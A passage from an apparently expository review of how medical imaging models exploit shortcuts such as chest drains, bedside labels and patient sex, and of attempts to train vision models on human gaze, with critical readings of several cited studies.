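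Shortcuts failing to transfer could explain this result, but so could the use of full images in the NIH test. For networks trained on blacked-out X-rays, both the hospital and the kind of image were new. This was also true of the networks trained on only the lungs, whose AUC for effusion was just 0.53. Testing each network on NIH images with the same parts removed would have isolated the effect of the hospital.

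Performance can also change between hospitals for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network on NIH images and tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Averaged over the findings each site shared with the NIH, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise probably reflects better labels, because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi ones. At Stanford, the network detected only 0.8% of edema cases, compared with 42% at the NIH, but it still ranked patients with edema above others quite well. The cut-off for calling an image positive was wrong for the new hospital, but someone who looked only at the missed cases could easily have blamed a shortcut.

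The study mainly aimed to find out whether a badly placed map can warn of a wrong answer. For each finding the network reported, the team calculated how strongly the Grad-CAM map was concentrated on the chest. At the NIH, this measure distinguished correct reports from false alarms with an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance. In Hanoi, the AUC was 0.62, still below the 0.69 for the network's own confidence. A rule fitted at the NIH to combine the measure with the network's confidence treated concentration on the chest as a slight sign of error. Adding the map therefore made error detection worse in Hanoi, where concentration on the chest tended to accompany correct reports.

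Much of that reversal may come from the different mix of diseases at the two sites. The result is also weak evidence about maps that miss the chest entirely, because fewer than 3% of the network's reports had less heat on the chest than an evenly spread map would. It still suggests that a hospital shouldn't judge individual answers by whether the map falls roughly in the right place.

### Balancing the suspected cue

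A tester who already suspects a particular cue can check it more directly by comparing the model's performance on patients with and without it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without them, as cited by Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*.

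Pedersen and colleagues repeated the comparison with MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and written reports, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. MedCLIP may depend less on drains, but the drain labels were poor. For patients without a pneumothorax, the labels came from software, which had marked 46% of the test images as showing a drain, and that seems far too many. The team also checked five images by eye and found drains in three that the software had labelled as having none. Errors like these mix images with and without drains, which can hide a real difference between the two groups.

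Testers can also change how often the cue goes with the disease. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a network to detect effusion on a set of X-rays in which a patient's sex predicted the answer 95% of the time. They then tested it on three sets of images:

| Training | Standard test set | No link between sex and effusion | Link reversed |
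|---|---|---|---|
| Sex predicts effusion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rare combinations shown more often | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Removing the link did not change the first network's AUC, presumably because the link was already weak in the standard test set. A tester who ran only that test would have missed the shortcut. When the link was reversed, the network did slightly worse than chance, so it had been using sex to make its predictions. Showing the rare combinations more often during training removed most of the problem and improved the AUC on all three sets.

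Balancing one cue does not remove the others. Müller and Berens warn that a network may contain several shortcuts and switch to another when one stops working. Balancing also requires someone to have thought of the cue and recorded it for each image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several ways of correcting shortcuts and found that this requirement makes many of them hard to use. The study also tested a tool for finding unknown cues by grouping similar attribution maps, but it worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images broke the pattern. A shortage of such images also made the choice between corrected models unreliable.

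### Locating a shortcut that people can't see

A patient's sex has no single location in an X-ray, and people may not notice what a network uses to recognise it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) developed OSCAR, a method for finding where in an image a model uses such an attribute as a shortcut. It compares three models: a test model, which is suspected of using the shortcut; a baseline model, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute was balanced; and an attribute model, which predicts the attribute itself.

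Software computes an attribution map from each model for every test image, divides the maps into regions and ranks the regions by importance. Taking the median rank of each region over all the images gives one profile per model: T for the test model, B for the baseline and S for the attribute model. T and S may be similar simply because both models look mostly at the chest, so OSCAR first removes whatever the baseline profile can predict:

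remainder of T = T − (a + b × B)

remainder of S = S − (c + d × B)

partial correlation = correlation(remainder of T, remainder of S)

The constants a, b, c and d give the best straight-line fit. A high partial correlation means that the test model relies more than the baseline does on the regions that reveal the patient's sex. If the test model used legitimate context or a real diffuse sign instead, the correlation should be near zero, because the baseline model would have learned to use the same evidence. OSCAR also calculates how much each region contributes to the correlation, to map the suspected shortcut.

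The team tested OSCAR on three tasks in which they deliberately made sex or gender predict the answer. For effusion on chest X-rays, the training set for the test model had 4,975 images of women with effusion, 4,975 of men without it, 25 of women without it and 25 of men with it. Partial correlations for this task were between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the team divided the images. They were between 0.85 and 0.97 for hair colour in photographs of faces, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI.

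As the team added more of the rare combinations to the training data, the correlations fell, as they should if OSCAR measures reliance on the shortcut. They became negative for faces but mostly faded towards zero for X-rays. The team suggests that gender cues in faces are local, so a network that stops using them moves its attention to other places, such as the hair. Sex cues in a chest X-ray, such as the shadow of breast tissue, are spread out, so there is no particular place for attention to move away from. The contribution maps fit this explanation, since they are concentrated on the lower face but scattered broadly across the chest. But the team says it isn't certain, and one type of network also seemed to use something local in a corner of the X-rays.

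Pedersen and colleagues tried to make the same distinction by attaching a small classifier to each of 17 points inside the network. In earlier experiments with artificial cues, networks had picked up diffuse noise in their early layers and local marks in later ones. The results for chest drains matched the pattern for local marks. The results for different scanners looked like the pattern for diffuse noise, but one scanner's images also had a letter "R" in the corner, and only four of its test patients had a pneumothorax.

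OSCAR detects differences in how much networks rely on a patient's sex, which a test for hidden information would miss. Software could predict sex from the internal values of the biased X-ray network with an AUC of 0.924, and from those of a network trained on balanced data with an AUC of 0.909, even though the second network relied on sex much less. A network can therefore contain information about sex without using it for the diagnosis.

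Locating a shortcut is less useful when it is spread across the whole image. Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspected regions and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. For faces, accuracy on that group rose from 21% to 75% with one type of network. For X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% with one type and fell from 35% to 33% with the other.

OSCAR needs aligned images and a record of the suspected attribute for each patient. It also depends on the attribution maps being faithful, which is one of the points in dispute when a map falls outside the annotated region. Its results are therefore more convincing when a test that doesn't use maps agrees with them, as the reversed test by Müller and Berens does for sex and effusion.

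### Editing the image

Matching compares different patients, who may differ in more than the suspected cue. Editing avoids this problem by adding or removing the cue in the same image and recording how the model's score changes. Editing is easy when the cue is a metal token or a printed letter, because a researcher can copy it from one X-ray and paste it into another.

This approach also works for a cue with no location, if someone can define the cue. Müller and Berens applied a filter to retinal scans that removed one narrow band of fine detail from the whole image, so no outline could have captured the change. In the training set, the filter went with drusen, small deposits under the retina, 95% of the time. The network's AUC was 0.99 on scans without the filter, 0.92 when the filter was unrelated to drusen, and 0.74 when the link was reversed.

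Chest drains and signs of disease are harder to edit, and researchers edit them with image generators, which can change more than the tester intended. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows that when four existing methods added edema to a chest X-ray, they also changed the patient's apparent age or race, as judged by software. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edited image may meet the request but alter another finding or move a medical device. If the model's score then changes, the tester can't tell which alteration caused it. Both papers propose generators that confine the edit to a chosen area, which helps with a drain but not with a texture that fills the breast. Testers can roughly estimate how much the score changes for irrelevant reasons by making a control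 edit of the same size that leaves the suspected cue alone.

### Tracing a shortcut inside the network

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the part of a transformer that responds to text printed on chest X-rays. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each of which calculates its own set of attention weights. One of the network's 144 heads stood out because it often gave a single patch a very large weight. In 62% of 200 X-rays, this head gave the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice the average weight of the centre. When the researchers replaced the corner with realistic-looking tissue, the head's weight on the corner fell in 79% of the images.

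This is good evidence that the head responds to printed text or something similar, but the evidence that the text affects a diagnosis is much weaker. Switching off the head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays changed 4.9% of predictions for images in which it attended to the corner, and 5.2% for the others. Switching off three suspected heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. If the network were using the text as a shortcut through these heads, switching them off should have changed a larger share of predictions for the images in which they attended to the text.

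Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other parts of the network hold the same information and make up for the loss. They may be right, but the results fit equally well with a network that detects the text but doesn't use it for diagnosis. They had found the head in a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned any link between hospital text and disease. So they have not traced a diagnostic shortcut to particular heads. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a better test.

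### A worked decision

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that detects effusion on chest X-rays. Its AUC is 0.90 on the hospital's own images. Radiologists outline the fluid at the base of the lung, but the model's map is usually brightest in an upper corner, outside the body. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The hospital first checks the map by covering parts of every image. Covering the bright corner lowers the AUC to 0.81 and covering the base of the lungs lowers it to 0.82, while covering the opposite corner leaves it at 0.90. The model uses the corner, as the map showed, but it also uses the place where the fluid is, which the map did not show. A diffuse sign of disease is unlikely, because covering one small area has such a large effect. The corner is too far from the lungs to be legitimate context.

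The corner contains a label that technicians attach when they X-ray a patient in bed. These patients are sicker and more often have fluid around the lungs. The hospital calculates the AUC separately for patients in bed and patients standing up, so that the label can't help the model. The AUC is 0.80 for patients in bed and 0.79 for standing patients. Only 40 of the standing patients had fluid around the lungs, so the margin of error for that group is about ±0.08.

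Next, the hospital pastes the label onto X-rays of standing patients without an effusion, which raises the share that the model flags from 8% to 19%. Pasting an unrelated label of the same size raises it only to 9%. The patients are the same in each comparison, so the label itself must be raising the score. The AUC is 0.79 at a second hospital, which doesn't use such labels. That figure alone would prove little, since the two hospitals differ in many ways, but it is consistent with the other results.

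The hospital should not use this model as it is. Part of its apparent accuracy comes from recognising that a patient is in bed, which the staff already know, and it is more likely to miss fluid in a patient who can stand. The developer could cover the labels, balance the two groups of patients and retrain the model. The hospital would then have to repeat the tests, because the new model might recognise bedside X-rays by the position of the arms instead.

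If covering any one area had made little difference and the AUC had stayed near 0.90 at the second hospital and in both groups of patients, the hospital would have no good reason to reject the model just because its map fell outside the radiologists' outline.

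## Training models to look where people look

Developers can train a model on recordings of people's gaze so that its attention matches theirs. If this made models more accurate, it would support the idea that a good model uses the evidence people look at.

### How the training works

Gaze training adds a second term to the error that ordinary training reduces. This term is the distance between the model's map and a gaze map of the same image:

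total error = task error + λ × distance(model's map, gaze map)

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much matching the gaze map counts in training. At zero, gaze has no effect, and at high values the model will match the gaze map even where that makes it less accurate.

Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, used this method to train models that describe what a person wearing a camera is doing or is about to do. They turned the person's gaze into a heat map and divided it into the same patches as the transformer uses. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

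distance = sum over patches of Aᵢ × log(Aᵢ / Hᵢ)

Aᵢ is the share of the model's attention weight on patch i, and Hᵢ is the share of human gaze on it. The distance is zero when the two maps are identical. It is high if the model attends to patches that people hardly looked at, but rises much less if the model ignores some patches they did look at. Once trained, the model needs only the images. Training with gaze improved predictions of the next action by up to 11% on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with the same models trained without gaze.

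### The effect on a global signal

Suppose a radiologist views an image divided into 100 patches, spending 80% of the time on five patches that contain a lesion and spreading the other 20% evenly over the remaining 95. If a model divides its attention equally among the five lesion patches, the distance between its attention and the radiologist's is 0.22, using natural logarithms. If a model attends equally to all 100 patches because it relies on a texture found throughout the tissue, the distance is 1.34.

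With λ set to 0.1, relying on the texture adds about 0.11 to the total error. The usual task error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so the texture makes up for this addition only if it raises that probability by about 12%, for instance from 0.72 to 0.80. If it raises the probability by less, training favours the lesion patches, even if the texture is a real sign of disease.

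The loss of information could be large. Suppose that each patch provides independent evidence with a d′ of 0.1 and that the model adds up this evidence using its attention weights. The d′ for the whole image is then

d′(image) = 0.1 / √(sum of Aᵢ²)

This gives 1.0 when attention is spread evenly and 0.28 when it matches the gaze map exactly. The AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.58 because the weights are now so concentrated on a few patches that the model gains little from the rest.

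But the network might keep using the texture and change only its attention weights. In a transformer's later layers, each patch contains information from other patches, so the model could attend to the lesion and still base its answer on texture from the whole breast. Training would then raise its agreement score but make its attention map a less faithful guide to what the model uses.

A gaze map also records a global signal poorly. Researchers know about this signal mainly from experiments with half-second views rather than from eye tracking. If a radiologist senses that a breast looks abnormal and then searches it, the gaze map records the search but not the texture that prompted it.

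### Different ways of using gaze

In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model should follow human gaze. They recorded the gaze of 58 people, not chosen for expertise, who answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched crowded scenes. The participants could zoom in and mark objects they had already counted. They completed 2,312 chart trials, 2,652 counting trials and 2,145 visual search trials. The team kept 698 of these 7,109 trials out of the training data.

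The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B on written solutions rather than penalising the distance between two maps. A larger AI model wrote each solution from the image, the question and the list of fixations, and cited points in the image. Before training, the team discarded solutions with wrong answers, repetition or contradictions. Versions of the training data differed in how strictly they used the fixations.

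To measure agreement, the team made a blurred map of the points that the trained model cited and scored it in bits per fixation, with an evenly filled map as the baseline. When the team used half of a person's fixations to predict the other half, the score was 1.97. The table gives these scores and the average accuracy on six public tests. The last two columns are for the same models after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and software rewards the correct ones.

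| Gaze in the training data | Accuracy | Bits per fixation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Bits after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Loose guide: the solution could skip fixations and add other places | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| Selected fixations, with no other places | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
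| Every fixation, shuffled between images | 55.8% | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| Raw fixations with the person's spoken thoughts | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |

Before any of this training, the model had an accuracy of 55.5% and a score of 0.46 bits. Learning from every fixation more than doubled its agreement with people but hardly improved its accuracy. Anyone choosing among the models by agreement before reinforcement learning would have picked this one, which was 8.3 percentage points less accurate than the model trained without gaze.

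The shuffled version paired each image with the fixations from a different image. This removed nearly all the agreement, yet accuracy was almost the same as with the correct fixations. In visual search, where the correct fixations might seem most useful, the shuffled version did slightly better (47.0% against 45.3%).

Requiring the model to write a step for every fixation may be part of the problem. The model trained this way often revisited earlier observations and got stuck in loops. Sarch and colleagues point out that human eye movements reflect limits of perception and memory that models don't share. A person may look at a chart's legend three times because they forgot a colour, and a model gains little from copying that.

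Gaze helped a little when used as a loose guide. Accuracy was 1.1 points higher than without gaze, and 1.9 points higher than with shuffled gaze used the same way, which gave 63.4% and 0.68 bits. The correct fixations therefore seem to have provided some useful information. The shuffled fixations probably did little harm because the large model was instructed to rely on the image whenever the fixations conflicted with it.

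### Agreement that appears without gaze

The reinforcement learning used no gaze data. The reward depended almost entirely on the correct answer, with 5% for the right format. Even so, the match with human gaze rose from 0.71 to 0.99 bits in the model that had never been trained on gaze. That model ended up nearly as close to human gaze as the one trained on every fixation, and it was 3.5 points more accurate.

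On these tasks, models can come to resemble people simply by getting better at the task. This makes sense when the evidence is in a particular place, because anyone reading a bar on a chart has to find that bar. But some of the increase came from the model citing more places. The share of human fixations close to one of the model's points rose from 38% to 52%, while the share of the model's points close to a human fixation rose only from 78% to 80%.

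Agreement with human gaze still did not reliably predict accuracy. The model trained without gaze and the loosely guided one were both 68.8% accurate, although their agreement scores were 0.99 and 1.15 bits. Another model, trained only by reinforcement learning, had an agreement score of 0.60 bits and was 66.7% accurate. That was more accurate than the model that had learned from every fixation, which scored 1.03 bits.

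The loosely guided model did give better evidence for its answers. Sarch and colleagues had another AI model check one cited point and its attached claim in each of 1,500 answers. The claim was right and the point was on or near the correct object in 74.9% of the guided model's answers, compared with 70.5% for the model trained without gaze. That would help someone check an answer. However, the model writes the points as part of its text, and the study did not test whether its answers depended on them.

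The two models also seemed to work differently. In its written reasoning, the guided model more often divided the task into steps and used landmarks to navigate the image, while the other model more often checked a result it had already reached. Both were equally accurate, so the more human-like approach was not clearly better.

These results may not carry over to radiology. The participants were not experts, and they could answer the questions by looking in the right places. None of the tasks involved a faint sign spread over the whole image. A radiologist's gaze might be a better guide than a layperson's, but it could also lead a model away from areas that the radiologist judged with peripheral vision.

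### Changing the map but not the answers

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a vision transformer directly on maps of human attention to 10,000 everyday photographs. These were approximate gaze maps, which came from people's use of a computer mouse rather than from an eye tracker. The total error combined two terms:

total error = change in the network's final representation + distance(attention rollout, human map)

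The first term penalised any departure from the original network's final representation, the list of numbers from which the network chooses its answer. Knights trained only the parts of the network that calculate attention, about a third of its parameters.

Training made the network's maps more like the human ones on all five scores, compared with both the original network and a control trained on maps shuffled between photographs. People attended more to animals and other people than to inanimate objects, and so did the networks, though less strongly. This preference was 0.077 in people, 0.021 in the original network, 0.025 in the shuffled control and 0.029 in the network trained on the correct maps. About half of the increase over the original network also appeared in the control.

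Accuracy barely changed on ordinary photographs, distorted ones, or objects shown from unusual angles. Knights concludes that human-like attention makes the network easier to interpret without reducing accuracy. But stable accuracy is not surprising, because the training was designed to preserve the final representation, and the part that turns it into an answer was frozen.

The result also raises the possibility that, as in the experiment by Baniecki and colleagues, training changed only the maps and not the evidence the network uses. Covering the newly highlighted areas and checking whether the answers changed more than before would help to settle this, but the study did not run this test.

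The same approach failed with a convolutional network, for which Knights used Grad-CAM maps. The correlation between these maps and the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and the network's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Adding a gaze term may not even make a model's maps more like human ones.

### Models that have to choose where to look

Hard-attention models process an image through a short series of glimpses, much as a person does. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) presents one that receives a sharp view of a small area and a coarse view of its surroundings, then chooses where to look next. It learned only from the correct labels, without gaze data. The sequence of glimpses is more informative than an ordinary attribution map, because the model cannot use fine detail from places it never looked at.

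The team tested several versions on small photographs with human gaze data. They scored each version's agreement with human gaze, subtracting what a model would get by always looking at the centre. The standard version classified 79.8% of the images correctly and scored 0.064 for agreement. A version with a different image-processing network classified 76.1% correctly but scored higher for agreement, at 0.080.

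Pan and colleagues call this trade-off an "alignment tax". They suggest that a model with a stronger image-processing network can recognise an object from almost any glimpse, so it has less need to search as people do. But the trade-off is not strict. With the stronger network but none of the parts that control the search, accuracy was 70.0% and the agreement score was −0.023, both worse than the full model's.

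Restricting a model to glimpses can itself reduce accuracy. On a set of larger photographs, one version of EVA classified 71.9% correctly, while a standard network that processed each full image reached 80.4%. This restriction might be especially harmful in mammography if the global signal is mostly fine texture, as the half-second experiments suggest. A hard-attention model would capture that texture only in the few places it sampled, and the coarse view would blur the rest.

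### Radiology models trained on gaze

Three recent systems learned from radiologists' gaze on chest X-rays: GazeX (Lee and colleagues), CoGaze (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing Like Radiologists*), and a model trained on the MIMIC-Eye collection (Riju, Anwar and colleagues, 2025, *Eyes on the Image*). All three used the REFLACX recordings, so their results are not independent evidence about how radiologists look at X-rays.

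A fair test would train the same network three times, using each X-ray's own gaze map, a map from another patient, and no gaze map. Chest X-rays look much alike, so another patient's map still shows that radiologists look mostly at the lungs and heart. If the model improved just as much with other patients' maps, or with one average map for every patient, it would have gained only a rough idea of where the chest is. Software that outlines the lungs could provide that without an eye tracker.

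| System | Effect of gaze in the team's own comparison | Shuffled gaze or average map as a control | Tests on images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeX | Scores fell when the team removed any one of three gaze exercises | Neither | Yes |
| CoGaze | F1 for reports rose from 0.507 to 0.522 | Neither in the main text | Yes, on several collections |
| MIMIC-Eye model | AUC rose from 0.822 to 0.823 when the team added the gaze term | Neither | None |

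GazeX learned from 2,442 gaze recordings through three exercises. It predicted where radiologists had looked before naming each finding, imitated the sequence of places they looked at, and put shuffled sequences back in order. The shuffling was part of the training, so it isn't a control. Removing any one exercise made the model report findings less accurately, but it also reduced the amount of training, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the gaze itself was responsible.

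GazeX answered 65.1% of questions about chest X-rays correctly, the best result among the models that Lee and colleagues compared, though some of the others had not been trained on that set of questions. It also had the highest F1 in their comparison of reports on a separate collection, IU X-ray, which it was not trained on. (F1 combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that the model reports.) The IU X-ray result suggests that GazeX works on images from collections it was not trained on, but not that gaze is the reason, because the comparison did not include the same model without gaze.

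CoGaze had gaze recordings for only 1,711 of its training cases, or 0.7% of the images. For each sentence the radiologist spoke, its gaze term rewards the model for matching that sentence to the patches of the X-ray the radiologist was looking at. Adding this term to a basic version of the model raised the F1 of its reports from 0.507 to 0.522.

That gain of 0.015 may be partly chance, because the team does not report how much F1 varies between repeated training runs. With the rest of CoGaze in place but only 18 gaze recordings, F1 was 0.489, lower than for the basic version with no gaze. It then rose steadily as the team added recordings, reaching 0.525 with the full set, which supports a real benefit. The choice of distance measure mattered at least as much, since replacing the team's formula with one based on overlap lowered F1 from 0.525 to 0.503.

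The paper's most impressive result comes from a test on tuberculosis X-rays from Shenzhen, where CoGaze had an AUC of 0.947 and the next best model had 0.715. CoGaze was not trained on those images, so the test is good evidence that it works on data from another source. But CoGaze differed from the other models in many ways besides its use of gaze. For example, it also learned from patients' symptoms and medical histories.

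The MIMIC-Eye model provides the weakest evidence for gaze training. Its gaze term adds four measures of distance: the squared difference between the maps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one minus the correlation, and the distance between the maps' centres. The abstract reports that including fixations raised the AUC from 0.821 to 0.849. But the detailed results show that nearly all of this gain came from a later step, in which the team added 493 validation cases to the 1,984 training cases.

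Before that step, the AUC was 0.822 without fixations and 0.823 with the gaze term. F1 (0.597), recall, precision and the final training error were identical to three decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence for two separately trained models and may be a copying error. A simpler version, which learned from the sequence of fixations without having to match a gaze map, had a higher AUC, 0.834, but with only 400 test cases the difference could easily be chance.

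The gaze term hardly changed the maps either. Their average correlation with the radiologists' gaze was 0.229 without the term and 0.237 with it. Riju and colleagues conclude that gaze training makes the model's attention easier to interpret without reducing its accuracy, but an increase of 0.008 is too small to support the claim about interpretability.
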